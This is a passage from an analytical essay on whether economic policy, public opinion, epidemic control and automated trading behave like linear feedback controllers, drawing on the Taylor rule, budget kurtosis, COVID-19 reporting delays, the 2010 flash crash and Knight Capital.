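$$\text{correction} = -\left(f_p\,\varepsilon + f_i\int \varepsilon\,dt + f_d\,\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\right)$$

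Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference between actual and desired production, and the three $f$ terms set the strength of each correction. Suppose a £1 billion fall in private spending would lower output by £4 billion if the government did nothing, because people who lose income spend less too. If the government raises its own spending by half of any shortfall in output (the proportional term, $f_p$), output falls by only £1.33 billion. Output never recovers fully, because the extra spending would stop if the gap closed. The integral term adds up past shortfalls, so spending keeps rising until the gap is gone, but it tends to overshoot. The derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing and damps the swings. McRuer and Krendel's pilot made the same kind of correction when the stick controlled an acceleration.

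According to an essay in Leeson's collection, Phillips's work was essentially a transcription of classical control methods that used economic ideas such as the multiplier to describe the process. Phillips still had to allow for lags that an engineer could have measured on a machine. In 1957 he examined how the pattern of these lags affects the outcome, since a policy that calms an economy under one pattern can make it swing under another.

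Simon and Phillips were designing regulators. They showed how a firm or a government could act as a linear controller, but did not show that any actually does.

David Kleinman, an engineer who had helped build the optimal control model of pilots, proposed applying its account of the human operator to economic control as well. *Towards Modeling Human Information Processing and Control in Economic Systems* (Kleinman, 1974) reported that the model had predicted performance in tasks from hovering to landing using the same few human parameters each time, including a delay of about 0.2 seconds. Kleinman expected these numbers to have little relation to economic control. Obtaining information would probably take far longer than thinking about it, and public reaction might limit how quickly a policymaker could change course, as muscles limit a pilot.

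Kleinman doubted that policymaking would have the same rhythm as manual tracking. He expected long periods of gathering information, then a decision, then a wait to see what happened, which is how people steer submarines and supertankers. He hoped to transfer the form of the tracking model, in which an operator estimates the state of the system from an internal model and then corrects it. To fit such a model, a researcher would need a record of what the policymaker was told at each point and did in response. Kleinman thought real economic records might not contain this, and suggested laboratory experiments with experienced economists. All his evidence came from vehicles and gunsights, and his proposal covered only a single person, not a committee.

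### The Taylor rule as a describing function

Nineteen years later, the economist John Taylor wrote down a linear rule for a real committee. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, related the interest rate that the US Federal Reserve steers, the federal funds rate, to inflation and output:

$$r = p + 0.5\,y + 0.5\,(p-2) + 2$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate in percent, $p$ is inflation over the previous four quarters, and $y$ is the percentage by which output is above or below its trend. The rule's inflation target is 2 percent. When inflation is at its target and output is at its trend, the interest rate is 4 percent.

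Suppose prices in some quarter are 4 percent higher than a year earlier and output is 1 percent above trend. The rule gives $4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2$, or 7.5 percent. If the Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets the rate at 7 percent, the residual is minus half a percentage point.

Collecting the terms gives $r = 1 + 1.5p + 0.5y$, so each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points. The rate has to rise by more than one point for each point of inflation. If inflation rose by a point and the Fed raised the rate by only 0.8 points, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms, people would borrow and spend more, and prices would rise faster. Similarly, the lake's managers had to cut weed faster than the excess grew.

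Taylor plotted the rule against the actual rate for 1987 to 1992 and found that it fitted "remarkably well". He had chosen round coefficients broadly in line with research on simulated economies instead of estimating them from the Fed's record, which makes the match more impressive than an ordinary fit. But he could see the record when he chose them, the period is less than six years long, and he judged the match from a graph, without a statistical test.

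If Taylor's rule is treated as a describing function, it is the linear part of the Fed's behaviour, and the residual corresponds to the remnant. Much of the remnant in tracking looks like noise, but the largest residual in Taylor's graph has a known cause. The Fed lowered rates in response to the stock market crash of October 1987, which the rule does not include.

The oil shock of 1990 is more instructive. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, and the price of oil rose from $21 a barrel at the end of July to $46 in mid-October. The president's economic advisers estimated that a temporary 50 percent rise in oil prices would raise the overall price level by about 1 percent and, after a longer delay, lower output by about as much. Under the rule, an extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points, and the later fall in output lowers it by only half a point. Taylor thought that raising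 rates would be a mistake if the oil price was going to fall again. Futures prices suggested that it would, because oil for delivery in December 1991 rose by only about $4 while the current price rose by $25.

Earlier that year, yields on ten-year US bonds had risen by 0.75 points, possibly because investors expected inflation. But economists estimated with their models that the heavy investment and borrowing needed for German unification could push up interest rates worldwide by about a percentage point. That was enough to account for the rise without fear of inflation, so the rise gave the Fed no reason to change its policy.

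In Rasmussen's terms, both cases required reasoning about a number as a symbol instead of correcting it as a signal. An analyst who treats the residual as noise would discard some of the decisions that took the most thought.

The coefficients may also change over time. *The Rules-Discretion Cycle in Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (Taylor, 2011) describes American policy as swinging between rules and discretion, with a move towards discretion in the 1960s and 1970s. *A Historical Analysis of Monetary Policy Rules* (Taylor, 1999) examines monetary history era by era. In a tracking experiment, by comparison, the experimenter knows when the task has changed.

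### What officials could see at the time

Statistical agencies revise their figures for output and prices, sometimes for years. In 2001 the economist Athanasios Orphanides applied Taylor's formula to the figures Fed officials had when they made their decisions, and got considerably different interest rates from those based on revised figures. He concluded that rules fitted to revised data misrepresent how officials behaved, and found that a rule based on the Fed's own forecasts described its decisions better.

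Taylor compared output with a trend of 2.2 percent growth a year from 1984 to 1992, but nobody in 1987 knew how output would grow over the next five years.

Wrong data can create a remnant where there is none. Suppose that a central bank always moves its rate by exactly half of the output gap it sees, and that later revisions to the gap are unrelated to the first estimates and vary as much as those estimates do. An analyst who has only the revised figures will find that the bank responds by a quarter of the gap and that half of the variation in its decisions is unexplained, even though the bank followed a linear rule and made no random moves. The method therefore depends on the record Kleinman demanded of what the policymaker knew, and the Fed keeps such records.

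Misjudging the output gap can also do damage. Suppose officials think output is 5 percent below trend when it is only 1 percent below. If they cut the interest rate by half a point for each percent of shortfall, they will set it 2 percentage points too low. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) reports Orphanides's argument that overaggressive corrections contributed to the "stagflation" of the 1970s, when high inflation and weak growth occurred together.

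### How long a change in interest rates takes to work

After a central bank changes its interest rate, it has to wait for prices to respond. Havranek and Rusnak (2013) collected 67 studies that estimate how long prices take to reach their lowest point after a rise in interest rates. The average was 29 months, and the maximum fall in prices after a rise of one percentage point averaged 0.9 percent. The lag was 25 to 50 months in developed economies and 10 to 20 months in post-transition economies, such as those of formerly communist Europe. Financial development explained the difference best, and prices responded more slowly where the financial system was more developed.

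Other ways of combining such studies give very different answers. After adjustments for commonly criticised choices, such as leaving commodity prices out of the model, the average estimate is a fall of 0.33 percent that reaches its lowest point after only half a year. *Monetary Policy Has a Long-Lasting Impact on Credit* (2023) extends the question to lending and draws on 91 statistical studies.

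The difference in lag affects how quickly a bank can try to correct prices. Suppose a bank tries to close a fixed share of the gap between prices and their target each year, and each decision takes full effect all at once after the lag. With a lag of 29 months, prices would overshoot if that share were above about 15 percent, and would never settle if it were above 65 percent. With a lag of six months, both limits would be almost five times higher.

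These limits are too strict, because prices begin to fall well before their lowest point. They still show that an economy can have a stable relationship between gaps and interest rates while officials remain unsure how close they are to making things worse. Brian Hayes, who wrote the American Scientist article, knew of no routine stability analysis for the monetary and fiscal policy of major economies. He also pointed out that Taylor's formulas ignore the instability a controller can cause.

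### The public as a thermostat

In monetary policy, officials measure the gap themselves. In a democracy, voters may do part of the measuring. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people's demand for more or less government spending reflects the difference between the spending they want and the spending they have:

$$R = P^* - P, \qquad \Delta R = \Delta P^* - \Delta P$$

Here $P^*$ is the preferred level, $P$ is the actual level, and $R$ is the relative preference, or how much more the public wants. $\Delta$ means the change from one year to the next. If the public's preferred level of defence spending is 100 units and the government spends 90, the gap is 10. If the government adds 6 units, the gap shrinks to 4, and demand for more spending falls although nobody's ideal has changed. If spending reaches 105, the public wants less.

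Wlezien used American surveys from 1973 to 1991 that asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and on five social areas: cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", and compared changes in this difference with changes in congressional appropriations. For defence, and for the social programmes combined, support for more spending fell after appropriations increased and rose after they decreased.

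The survey answers resemble the screen in a compensatory task because they contain only the error, which is the difference between how much people want the government to spend and how much they think it spends. The answers don't include either amount, so Wlezien had to estimate changes in the preferred level indirectly. For defence, he used the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it.

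Wlezien's results are good evidence of negative feedback but a weak test of linearity. Preferences, appropriations and attitudes to the Soviet Union have no common unit, so he could predict the direction of each effect but not its size. He had only 15 years of appropriations data. He also tested only how the public responds to policy, while regulation also requires politicians to respond to the public.

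One reason to expect public opinion to respond fairly smoothly to spending is that people differ in how much spending would satisfy them. A small increase changes a few people's answers, and a larger increase changes more. The total response can therefore be close to linear, even though each person in the survey has only three possible answers and changes abruptly from one to another.

People also have to notice that policy has changed. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) presents research by Stuart Soroka and Wlezien, who find that television and newspaper coverage is a good signal of the direction of national policy. They also find that the public as a whole responds, not only its best-informed members.

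*The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, applies the thermostatic model to partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about. It uses separate models for nonpartisan issues and for cultural shifts, where changing social values produce long-term trends in opinion. The thermostatic model fits these trends poorly because opinion keeps moving in one direction for decades.

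### Budgets that stay still and then jump

A legislature combines its members' views differently from a poll. If 10 percent of a survey's respondents change their minds, the result moves by 10 points, but the same shift among legislators may leave the law unchanged, because a bill needs a majority in each chamber and, in the United States, usually the president's signature.

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) illustrates the consequences with Social Security, the American public pension. Congress amended the programme in 1939 and then made only two very minor changes in the next decade, despite pressure from two presidents, major advisory reports and many bills, 54 of them in 1941 alone. In 1950 it raised benefits by 77 percent and covered many more people. Inflation-adjusted spending, which had grown by 3 percent in the preceding fiscal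 year, grew by 25 percent in the next and 37 percent in the one after that.

A simple calculation shows how such a record differs from a linear response. Suppose the need for a programme grows by 5 percent a year. A legislature that responded linearly would raise spending by about 5 percent a year. A legislature that acts only once the gap between need and spending has reached 70 percent would leave spending unchanged for eleven years and then raise it by 71 percent. The two responses would look the same if compared once every eleven years, but would show almost no similarity if compared every year.

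Jones and colleagues examined 15 sets of data with more than 305,000 observations in total, including budgets, laws, congressional hearings, news coverage, elections and stock returns. They looked at how often changes of different sizes occurred, using a measure called kurtosis:

$$k = \frac{\text{mean of } (x-\mu)^4}{\left[\text{mean of } (x-\mu)^2\right]^2}$$

Here $x$ is a change and $\mu$ is the average change. Raising deviations to the fourth power gives great weight to rare, large ones. For a bell curve, $k$ is 3. If a budget changes by 1 percent in 98 years out of 100 and by 30 percent in the other two, with equal numbers of rises and cuts, $k$ is about 45.

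All 15 data sets had a kurtosis above that of a bell curve. Most best fitted a double-exponential distribution, which has a $k$ of 6. About one change in 1,200 in such a distribution is more than five standard deviations from the average, compared with one in 1.7 million for a bell curve. Changes in budgets fitted a Paretian distribution, or power law, which has even heavier tails, meaning that extreme changes are more common. For power laws with very heavy tails, $k$ has no finite value, and the figure an analyst calculates tends to grow as more data arrive.

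A linear controller with bell-curve inputs could not have produced these records, just as it could not have produced the stick pulses in tracking. The political scientist John Padgett had earlier described a process that might have produced them, in which officials go through options one at a time, such as larger and larger cuts, until they find one that meets their constraints. He showed that this process leads to a power law, while gradual adjustment of budgets leads to a bell curve.

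Jones and colleagues attribute the jumps to friction. Noticing a problem, gathering information and reaching agreement all take effort, so institutions ignore many signals and then react strongly to a few. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) develop this idea into a general model in which governments process information disproportionately because political attention is scarce.

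Yet high kurtosis can arise without friction. A linear regulator would also produce large responses if the disturbances were occasionally enormous, as in a war. Pooling different programmes can have the same effect. Suppose that nine programmes in ten have yearly changes with a standard deviation of 2 percent, while the tenth, perhaps disaster relief, has a standard deviation of 20 percent. Even if each programme's changes follow a normal distribution, the pooled data will have a kurtosis of about 25. The best-known chart of American budget changes pools many programmes in this way. Stock returns also have heavy tails, although buying a share requires only the seller's consent.

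Comparisons between institutions are stronger evidence. Jones and colleagues found that kurtosis is higher when decisions are harder to reach, so it is higher for late steps in lawmaking than for early ones such as hearings. Baumgartner (2009) reports the same ordering within each of several countries. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found power-law budget changes in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary, with parameters that varied with each country's formal institutions. Mixed programmes alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

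The heavy tails seem secure, and *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* (2014) describes them as highly robust. Their exact shape is less certain. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that the usual graphs can mislead researchers into seeing a power law. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate over whether L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that works better with small samples, captures the features that the theory is about.

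Kurtosis also doesn't depend on the order of budget changes, so it can't distinguish a run of large increases, such as Social Security had after 1950, from isolated jumps. It is good evidence that a legislature's yearly responses are not linear, but it can't show what the legislature was responding to or how late it responded.

### People who learn the rule

Economists' interest in control theory peaked in the early 1970s, when they held a series of joint conferences with control engineers. It declined after 1976, partly because of an objection by the economist Robert Lucas. He argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a model fitted under the old policy can't predict the effects of a new one.

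For example, suppose tax cuts have been rare, people expect them to last, and households spend 80 cents of every dollar they gain from a cut. A government notices this and adopts a rule of cutting taxes in every recession and raising them again afterwards. Households that understand the rule know the money is temporary and save most of it, so they no longer spend 80 cents of every dollar.

In tracking, the person adapts to the process, and the crossover relation describes how. Lucas argued that an economy also adapts to its controller. A describing function of the Fed might be accurate for years and still be useless for predicting what would happen if the Fed became twice as aggressive.

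Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott added a different objection in 1977. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build. A government that chose the best action at every point would therefore end up worse off than one that could bind itself in advance.

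Inflation can work the same way. If a central bank promises 2 percent inflation and unions agree to wages on that basis, the bank can raise employment for a while by letting inflation reach 4 percent. Unions that expect this will ask for higher wages from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Acting faster would not help, because the problem comes from the bank's freedom to change its policy after wages are set. Kydland and Prescott's objection therefore differs from the bandwidth argument, in which a quick enough response would solve the problem.

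Hayes offers two replies to Lucas in American Scientist. The first is that the controller and the process affect each other in any feedback loop, yet engineers can often show that the two settle down together. The second is that, in game theory, a regulator and the people it regulates generally have an equilibrium in which neither side gains by changing strategy. Both replies show that mutual adjustment need not go on for ever, but they do not defend the predictions Lucas criticized, which were based on the old measurements.

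Hayes's empirical reply to Lucas is more relevant. Ray Fair of Yale tested versions of his model of the American economy in which people look ahead to future policy, and concluded that this behaviour is uncommon. Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed reached a similar conclusion. If few people study the policy rule, measurements made under an earlier policy may remain useful for longer than Lucas feared, at least when the change in policy is modest.

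The research behind Taylor's rule addressed this objection by simulating economies in which people form correct expectations about policy. One comparison covered nine multicountry models, seven of which made this assumption. Rules that responded directly to prices and output did better than rules based on the money supply or exchange rates, though the best strength of response differed between models. Taylor (2013) recalls that the new theory of expectations strengthened the economic case for rules.

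A published rule that officials keep to also addresses the problem Kydland and Prescott raised, because people can see when the bank breaks its promise. Taylor thought a rule had to stay in place for at least several years to bring this benefit. He warned that people would not understand or believe a new rule at once, and that existing wage contracts and loans would keep them from adjusting quickly. The first years might therefore go quite differently from the simulations. He later conceded that the line between rules and discretion is hard to draw in practice, and suggested that central banks report more on how they use rules.

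When a committee adopts a formula, the formula will describe its decisions well, but this is evidence that the committee kept its promise rather than that it naturally tends to respond in proportion. In his 1993 article, Taylor proposed that the Fed's staff include his rule in the briefing books for its meetings, and Hayes thinks that such rules may well have influenced the Fed's later decisions. The rule's match with decisions from 1987 to 1992 is therefore clearer evidence of how the committee behaved on its own than any later match.

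A regulator that doesn't know which model of the economy is right can also use robust control. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland argue that a good simple rule should come close to the best result in each of several models instead of being ideal in one. They doubt that a real central bank could carry out the fully optimal policy, which would respond to every variable and every shock. Their approach reduces the damage from mistakes about the economy, but it cannot guarantee good results if people respond in a way that none of the models includes.

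### Where the linear form fits

The records support a linear description most clearly when an institution makes a decision often, measures the quantity it is trying to control, and has one main instrument it can adjust on its own. Setting an interest rate and setting the weekly output of Simon's factory are both examples.

Even then, the rule fits only within a limited range. If inflation is zero and output is 6 percent below trend, Taylor's rule gives an interest rate of minus 2 percent. Central banks cannot set rates far below zero because people would hold cash instead, so in a deep recession they turn to measures that the rule doesn't include. Sterman's ordering rule also stopped at zero. Emergency decisions, like those after the 1987 crash, may also depart from the rule.

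Major legislation has almost none of these features. A pension reform happens perhaps once a decade, the parties disagree about what the gap is, and no single person or committee can make the change. Opinion on government spending has some of them, because pollsters measure it regularly, but the public can act on it only by voting.

The same legislature can belong in both groups. When unemployment rises, benefit payments rise and tax receipts fall without a new vote. Economists call these automatic stabilisers, and Taylor counts them as a policy rule. If twice as many people lose their jobs, roughly twice as much extra money goes out within weeks. Congress may take years to agree on the level of benefits, but once it has, that delay no longer affects each payment.

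A legislature can also get the sign of such a rule wrong. In the summer of 1990, an American law set fixed targets for the federal deficit and required across-the-board spending cuts if the government missed them, even if a recession had caused the deficit. A fall in output would have led to spending cuts, which would have lowered output further. In the weeks after the oil shock, negotiators revised the law so that the targets would move with the economy.

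## Epidemic control and automated trading as test cases

Central bankers have only rough estimates of how long their decisions take to work. Epidemic control and automated trading offer better measurements. In early 2020, governments published daily counts of COVID-19 cases, which showed how fast the epidemic was growing and how long an order took to affect the figures. Stock exchanges record the exact time of every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a crash second by second.

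### COVID-19 in early 2020

In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (2020), Francesco Casella, an engineer in Milan, asked whether governments could steer the epidemic using daily reports of positive tests. He fitted a simple model to the first outbreaks in four countries. In the model, people catch the virus, become infectious a few days later, and then stay ill for some time without infecting anyone else. The government controls only the rate of infection, which it can lower with stricter measures.

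The table shows some of his estimates. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows when this number is above 1.

| Country | Doubling time at first (days) | Doubling time just before lockdown (days) | Reporting delay (days) | Reproduction number before lockdown | Reproduction number after lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5 | 4.3 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
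| Italy | 2.6 | 5.2 | 9 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| France | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12 | 2.3 | 0.74 |
| UK | 3.4 | 5.8 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.97 |

Reports were late because most people took a test only after they had serious symptoms, and laboratories could then take a week or more to return the result. Casella allows another two to four days for a government to choose a measure and put it into effect. The total delay was therefore 11 to 16 days, during which an outbreak doubled two to four times even at the slower pace just before lockdown.

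He considered two strategies. In the first, which epidemiologists call mitigation, a government lets the virus spread at a rate that hospitals can handle, and tightens or relaxes its measures to keep it there. The British government followed this strategy until 16 March 2020, and the Swedish government was still following it in June. This is the same task as holding the lake's weed at 50 hectares. The proportional rule for the lake required a delay of less than 1.44 doubling times, and the delays in all four countries were longer.

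Casella set a stricter limit, because a government also needs room for error about how well its measures work. He cites a study of eleven European countries, which estimated that a lockdown cuts the reproduction number by 50 percent on average, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 80 percent. To keep the loop from magnifying any disturbance more than twofold, the delay must be under 0.225 doubling times. With a delay of 12 days, the outbreak would have to take at least 53 days to double, which corresponds to a reproduction number of at most about 1.1. Halving the total delay would raise that limit only to about 1.2.

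These figures come from linear control theory, and Casella says he knows of no theorem that extends them to every possible policy. He treats them as a benchmark and thinks they may explain why a rival proposal, which alternated short lockdowns with open periods, sometimes let the epidemic grow out of control in simulations.

The second strategy is suppression. When the number of reported active cases reaches a threshold, the government imposes measures strict enough to bring the reproduction number below 1, and keeps them in place. This can work despite a long delay, because the government doesn't have to judge the strength of its measures precisely. But the delay makes the peak much higher. New reports keep rising for 9 to 12 days after the order, and active cases rise for longer, because people take about a month to recover. In Casella's model, active cases grew eightfold after the lockdown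 in Italy and tenfold in France.

Suppose a country has 5,000 intensive-care beds and, as in Italy, 4 percent of active cases need one. The beds are full at 125,000 active cases. If active cases will grow eightfold after the government orders a lockdown, it has to give the order by about 15,600 cases, when patients occupy only 625 beds. A minister who waits until the wards look busy will act far too late. At Italy's rate of growth before lockdown, waiting one more week makes the peak about two and a half times higher.

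In all four countries, new cases stopped rising after the lockdown, with the delay shown in the table. Cases then fell in China, Italy and France, but only levelled off in the UK. This is good evidence that suppression can work, but it is not a successful forecast, because Casella tuned his model by hand to these same outbreaks and chose the reporting delay to match the time between each lockdown and the peak in new cases.

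The record is a weaker test of Casella's claim about fine adjustment. The UK gave up mitigation within weeks, and he did not fit his model to Sweden, the obvious test. France and England went back into national lockdown that autumn, as expected if gentler adjustments had failed to hold the virus steady. But governments may also have waited because lockdowns were costly and unpopular, and a shorter reporting delay would not have changed that.

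### A bandwidth argument with measurements

Casella's argument about mitigation is a bandwidth argument. Unlike many such arguments, it uses a growth rate and a delay that were both estimated from the outbreaks he was writing about. He didn't need to model how ministers respond to bad news, because most of the delay came from the course of the illness and laboratory work. Even if every cabinet had decided instantly, the reports would still have been 9 to 12 days old.

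Governments working from these reports were too slow to hold a fast-growing epidemic at a chosen level, but not too slow to stop it. Someone who knew only that the virus moved faster than governments could not have predicted this difference.

The model's main gap is that it doesn't explain why people change their behaviour. In France, growth slowed about two weeks before the lockdown, and the doubling time rose from 2.8 to 5.3 days with no order in force. Casella says the cause is unknown, but suggests that news from Italy may have frightened people into keeping their distance. In the UK, growth slowed after the government advised people to avoid pubs and theatres, which were still open. He estimates that about half of the total fall in the reproduction number came before the lockdown in both countries.

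If fear caused the change in France, people were acting on information that the government's case reports did not yet contain. They could see what was happening in Italy and act before the virus was common where they lived, which is feedforward. This was not enough to stop the outbreak, because the reproduction number was still about 2.3. Fear also makes the effect of the lockdown harder to measure, since people may have become more cautious on their own during the same days, whereas Casella's model attributes the whole second fall to the lockdown order. If people relax when the numbers improve, their behaviour becomes a second feedback loop, with its own delay, that the government doesn't control.

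### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Financial markets are a harder test of human control because prices can collapse in minutes or less. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. This account comes from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

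At 2:32 that afternoon, a fund manager started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Drum (2010), a journalist at *Mother Jones*, put the value of the sale at $4 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price, so it sold faster when trading was heavier.

By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Sellers who normally held contracts overnight had by then sold a net 80,000, while buyers who did so had bought only 50,000. Traders with shorter horizons had to buy the other 30,000. The CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* explains that market makers, including high-frequency traders, bought some of these contracts but tried to resell them, often within seconds.

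Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded about 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another. This raised the trading volume, which the seller's program used to set how fast it sold. By this time, orders to buy had shrunk to 1 percent of their size earlier in the day. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the high-frequency traders' trades with those of the three preceding days and found that their pattern did not change when prices fell.

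At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, as they were programmed to do when a chain of automatic sell orders could push the price too far. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the market reopened at about 1,056.50 and rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes, a gain of nearly 4 percent. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

Since the seller was still active during the recovery, the pause can't have worked by removing the cause of the fall. More likely, it gave buyers time to notice that the contracts had become cheap. But prices might have recovered without the pause. The exchange's pause function stopped trading 77 times in 2010, in products from energy to currencies. Comparing those pauses with similar falls where trading continued would give much better evidence than this one case.

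The pause also applied only to the futures. A second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45, this time for individual shares, and the futures exchange had no power to stop trading in those. The market-wide halts that American exchanges introduced after the crash of 1987 did not take effect either, because a fall of about 9 percent was too small to trigger them.

Drum's conclusion that these events were no longer happening "at human speeds" is true of the last few seconds, but the selling had been going on for thirteen minutes by then. That is enough time for a person to switch off a program if they know it is doing harm. The fund manager was like Wiener's factory owner, who could have stopped production at any time but did not know there was a reason to.

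### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight computers that ran the program but missed the eighth. That computer still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and didn't retest the old code.

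At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began e-mailing staff about an error. It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, the eighth computer kept buying and selling because it did not detect that its orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because many different kinds of trade passed through that account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the fault, the technicians removed the new software from the seven computers that were working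 properly, which activated the old code on those as well.

The account had a limit of $2 million, and the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If the positions built up evenly, they passed the limit in less than a second. Only a computer could have enforced the limit that quickly, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that stopped orders.

For the rest of the morning, human reaction time mattered little. Staff had almost an hour and a half before the opening, and then 45 minutes in which they could have disconnected the system, but they had no procedure specifying when to do so. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, they acted on a wrong diagnosis, so a faster response would have spread the fault earlier.

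### Is one second an important threshold?

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (preprint 2012, journal version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues proposed a boundary based on human reaction time. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast crashes and spikes. An event counted if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, roughly 14 per trading day. In one, a share lost 14 percent of its price in 25 milliseconds.

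Johnson and colleagues compared the length of these events with two human response times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a signal and react. Events longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern also found in price changes over longer periods. When the researchers included shorter events, the power law stopped fitting well, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They concluded that people help to set prices at timescales longer than this range and that machines alone set them at shorter ones.

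In their explanation, fast programs have to be simple, so there are few strategies to choose from and many programs use the same one. When they all act together, the price jumps. Their model reproduces the larger number of abrupt changes at short durations, but this doesn't show that the model is right. They had no data on who made each trade, and they acknowledge that such data may be needed to rule out other explanations. To explain why crashes and spikes have different thresholds, they also have to assume that traders watch for losses more closely than for gains.

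Later research leaves the cause open. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) compares price data from 2007 and 2008, when people and machines both traded, with data from 2014 and 2021, when trading was almost entirely automatic. It agrees that staff have very little chance to intervene in such short events, but names the behaviour of human traders as a possible cause. Human traders could cause such events because a person can take a minute to decide on a large order that then uses up the available offers in milliseconds.

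The one-second threshold doesn't determine whether people can control the market, even if Johnson and colleagues are right about who sets prices below it. No exchange or trading firm expected a person to step in during a 25-millisecond crash, so the outcome would be the same if people could react in a tenth of a second. People don't reliably stop slower events either. The flash crash lasted minutes and Knight's trades continued for three-quarters of an hour, hundreds or thousands of times longer than the threshold, and nobody intervened effectively in either case.

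Johnson and colleagues wrote that markets have no real-time controller, and that reducing the danger depends on choosing the trading rules carefully beforehand. Reaction time would matter if a firm's safety plan relied on an employee pressing a button within a second, but they did not assume such a plan.

### Rules made afterwards

Two weeks after the flash crash, the SEC announced that it was working with the exchanges on limits on how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide by the law firm Sidley, describes the resulting system. Each share has a price band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band, the share cannot trade outside it, and trading may pause.

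The exchanges also have market-wide halts. A fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it is nearly the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent stops trading until the next day. Futures have tighter limits at night, when fewer people are trading. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, share-index futures pause for two minutes if they move more than 3.5 percent within an hour.

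A third kind of rule acts before a trade. In November 2010, the SEC required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders if they are obviously wrong, duplicate other orders or would take the firm over a preset financial limit. This rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's system failed. Knight's staff had reviewed their controls and decided that they complied, and the chief executive had signed a certificate. The case provides little evidence about whether pre-trade limits work, because Knight did not have the ones that mattered, but it does show that a firm can lack limits that regulators require.

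The evidence that pauses work is encouraging but limited. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May 2010. They also warned that five seconds could be too short after important news. On 6 May, the price had fallen much further than the news could explain, so buyers only needed time to notice.

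In March 2020, as the epidemic spread, the 7 percent halt stopped trading on four days. On three of them, the S&P 500 still closed more than 7 percent down. These losses don't show that the halts failed, since investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, and prices might have fallen faster without a halt. But a halt can only give people time to think, and prices will fall if they still want to sell afterward.

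### Acting inside the loop or setting its limits

In all these cases, people who tried to make corrections during the fast part of the process did badly, while limits fixed in advance did better. The exchange's staff probably spent months designing the five-second pause, which a computer then applied at once. This is cascade control, and its outer loop can be very slow. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that in June 2014, four years after the crash, the SEC's chair was announcing more proposals to deal with destabilising trading strategies, but the existing pauses could operate without them.

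Suppression is a similar idea, because a government can choose the threshold and the measures before the cases arrive. But it is much harder to carry out than a trading halt. Every E-Mini order passes through one exchange, which can stop them all immediately and with certainty. To suppress a virus, a government has to persuade or compel millions of people to comply, and nobody knew in advance whether a lockdown would reduce infections by a little or a lot.

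A false alarm also does more harm in epidemic control than in automated trading. An unnecessary five-second pause barely affects traders, so an exchange can set a low threshold and accept dozens of pauses a year. An unnecessary lockdown closes schools and businesses, so a government has strong reasons to wait for more certainty, but each week it waits makes the peak higher. A preset limit therefore works best where someone can stop the process quickly and with little disruption.

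### What preset limits miss

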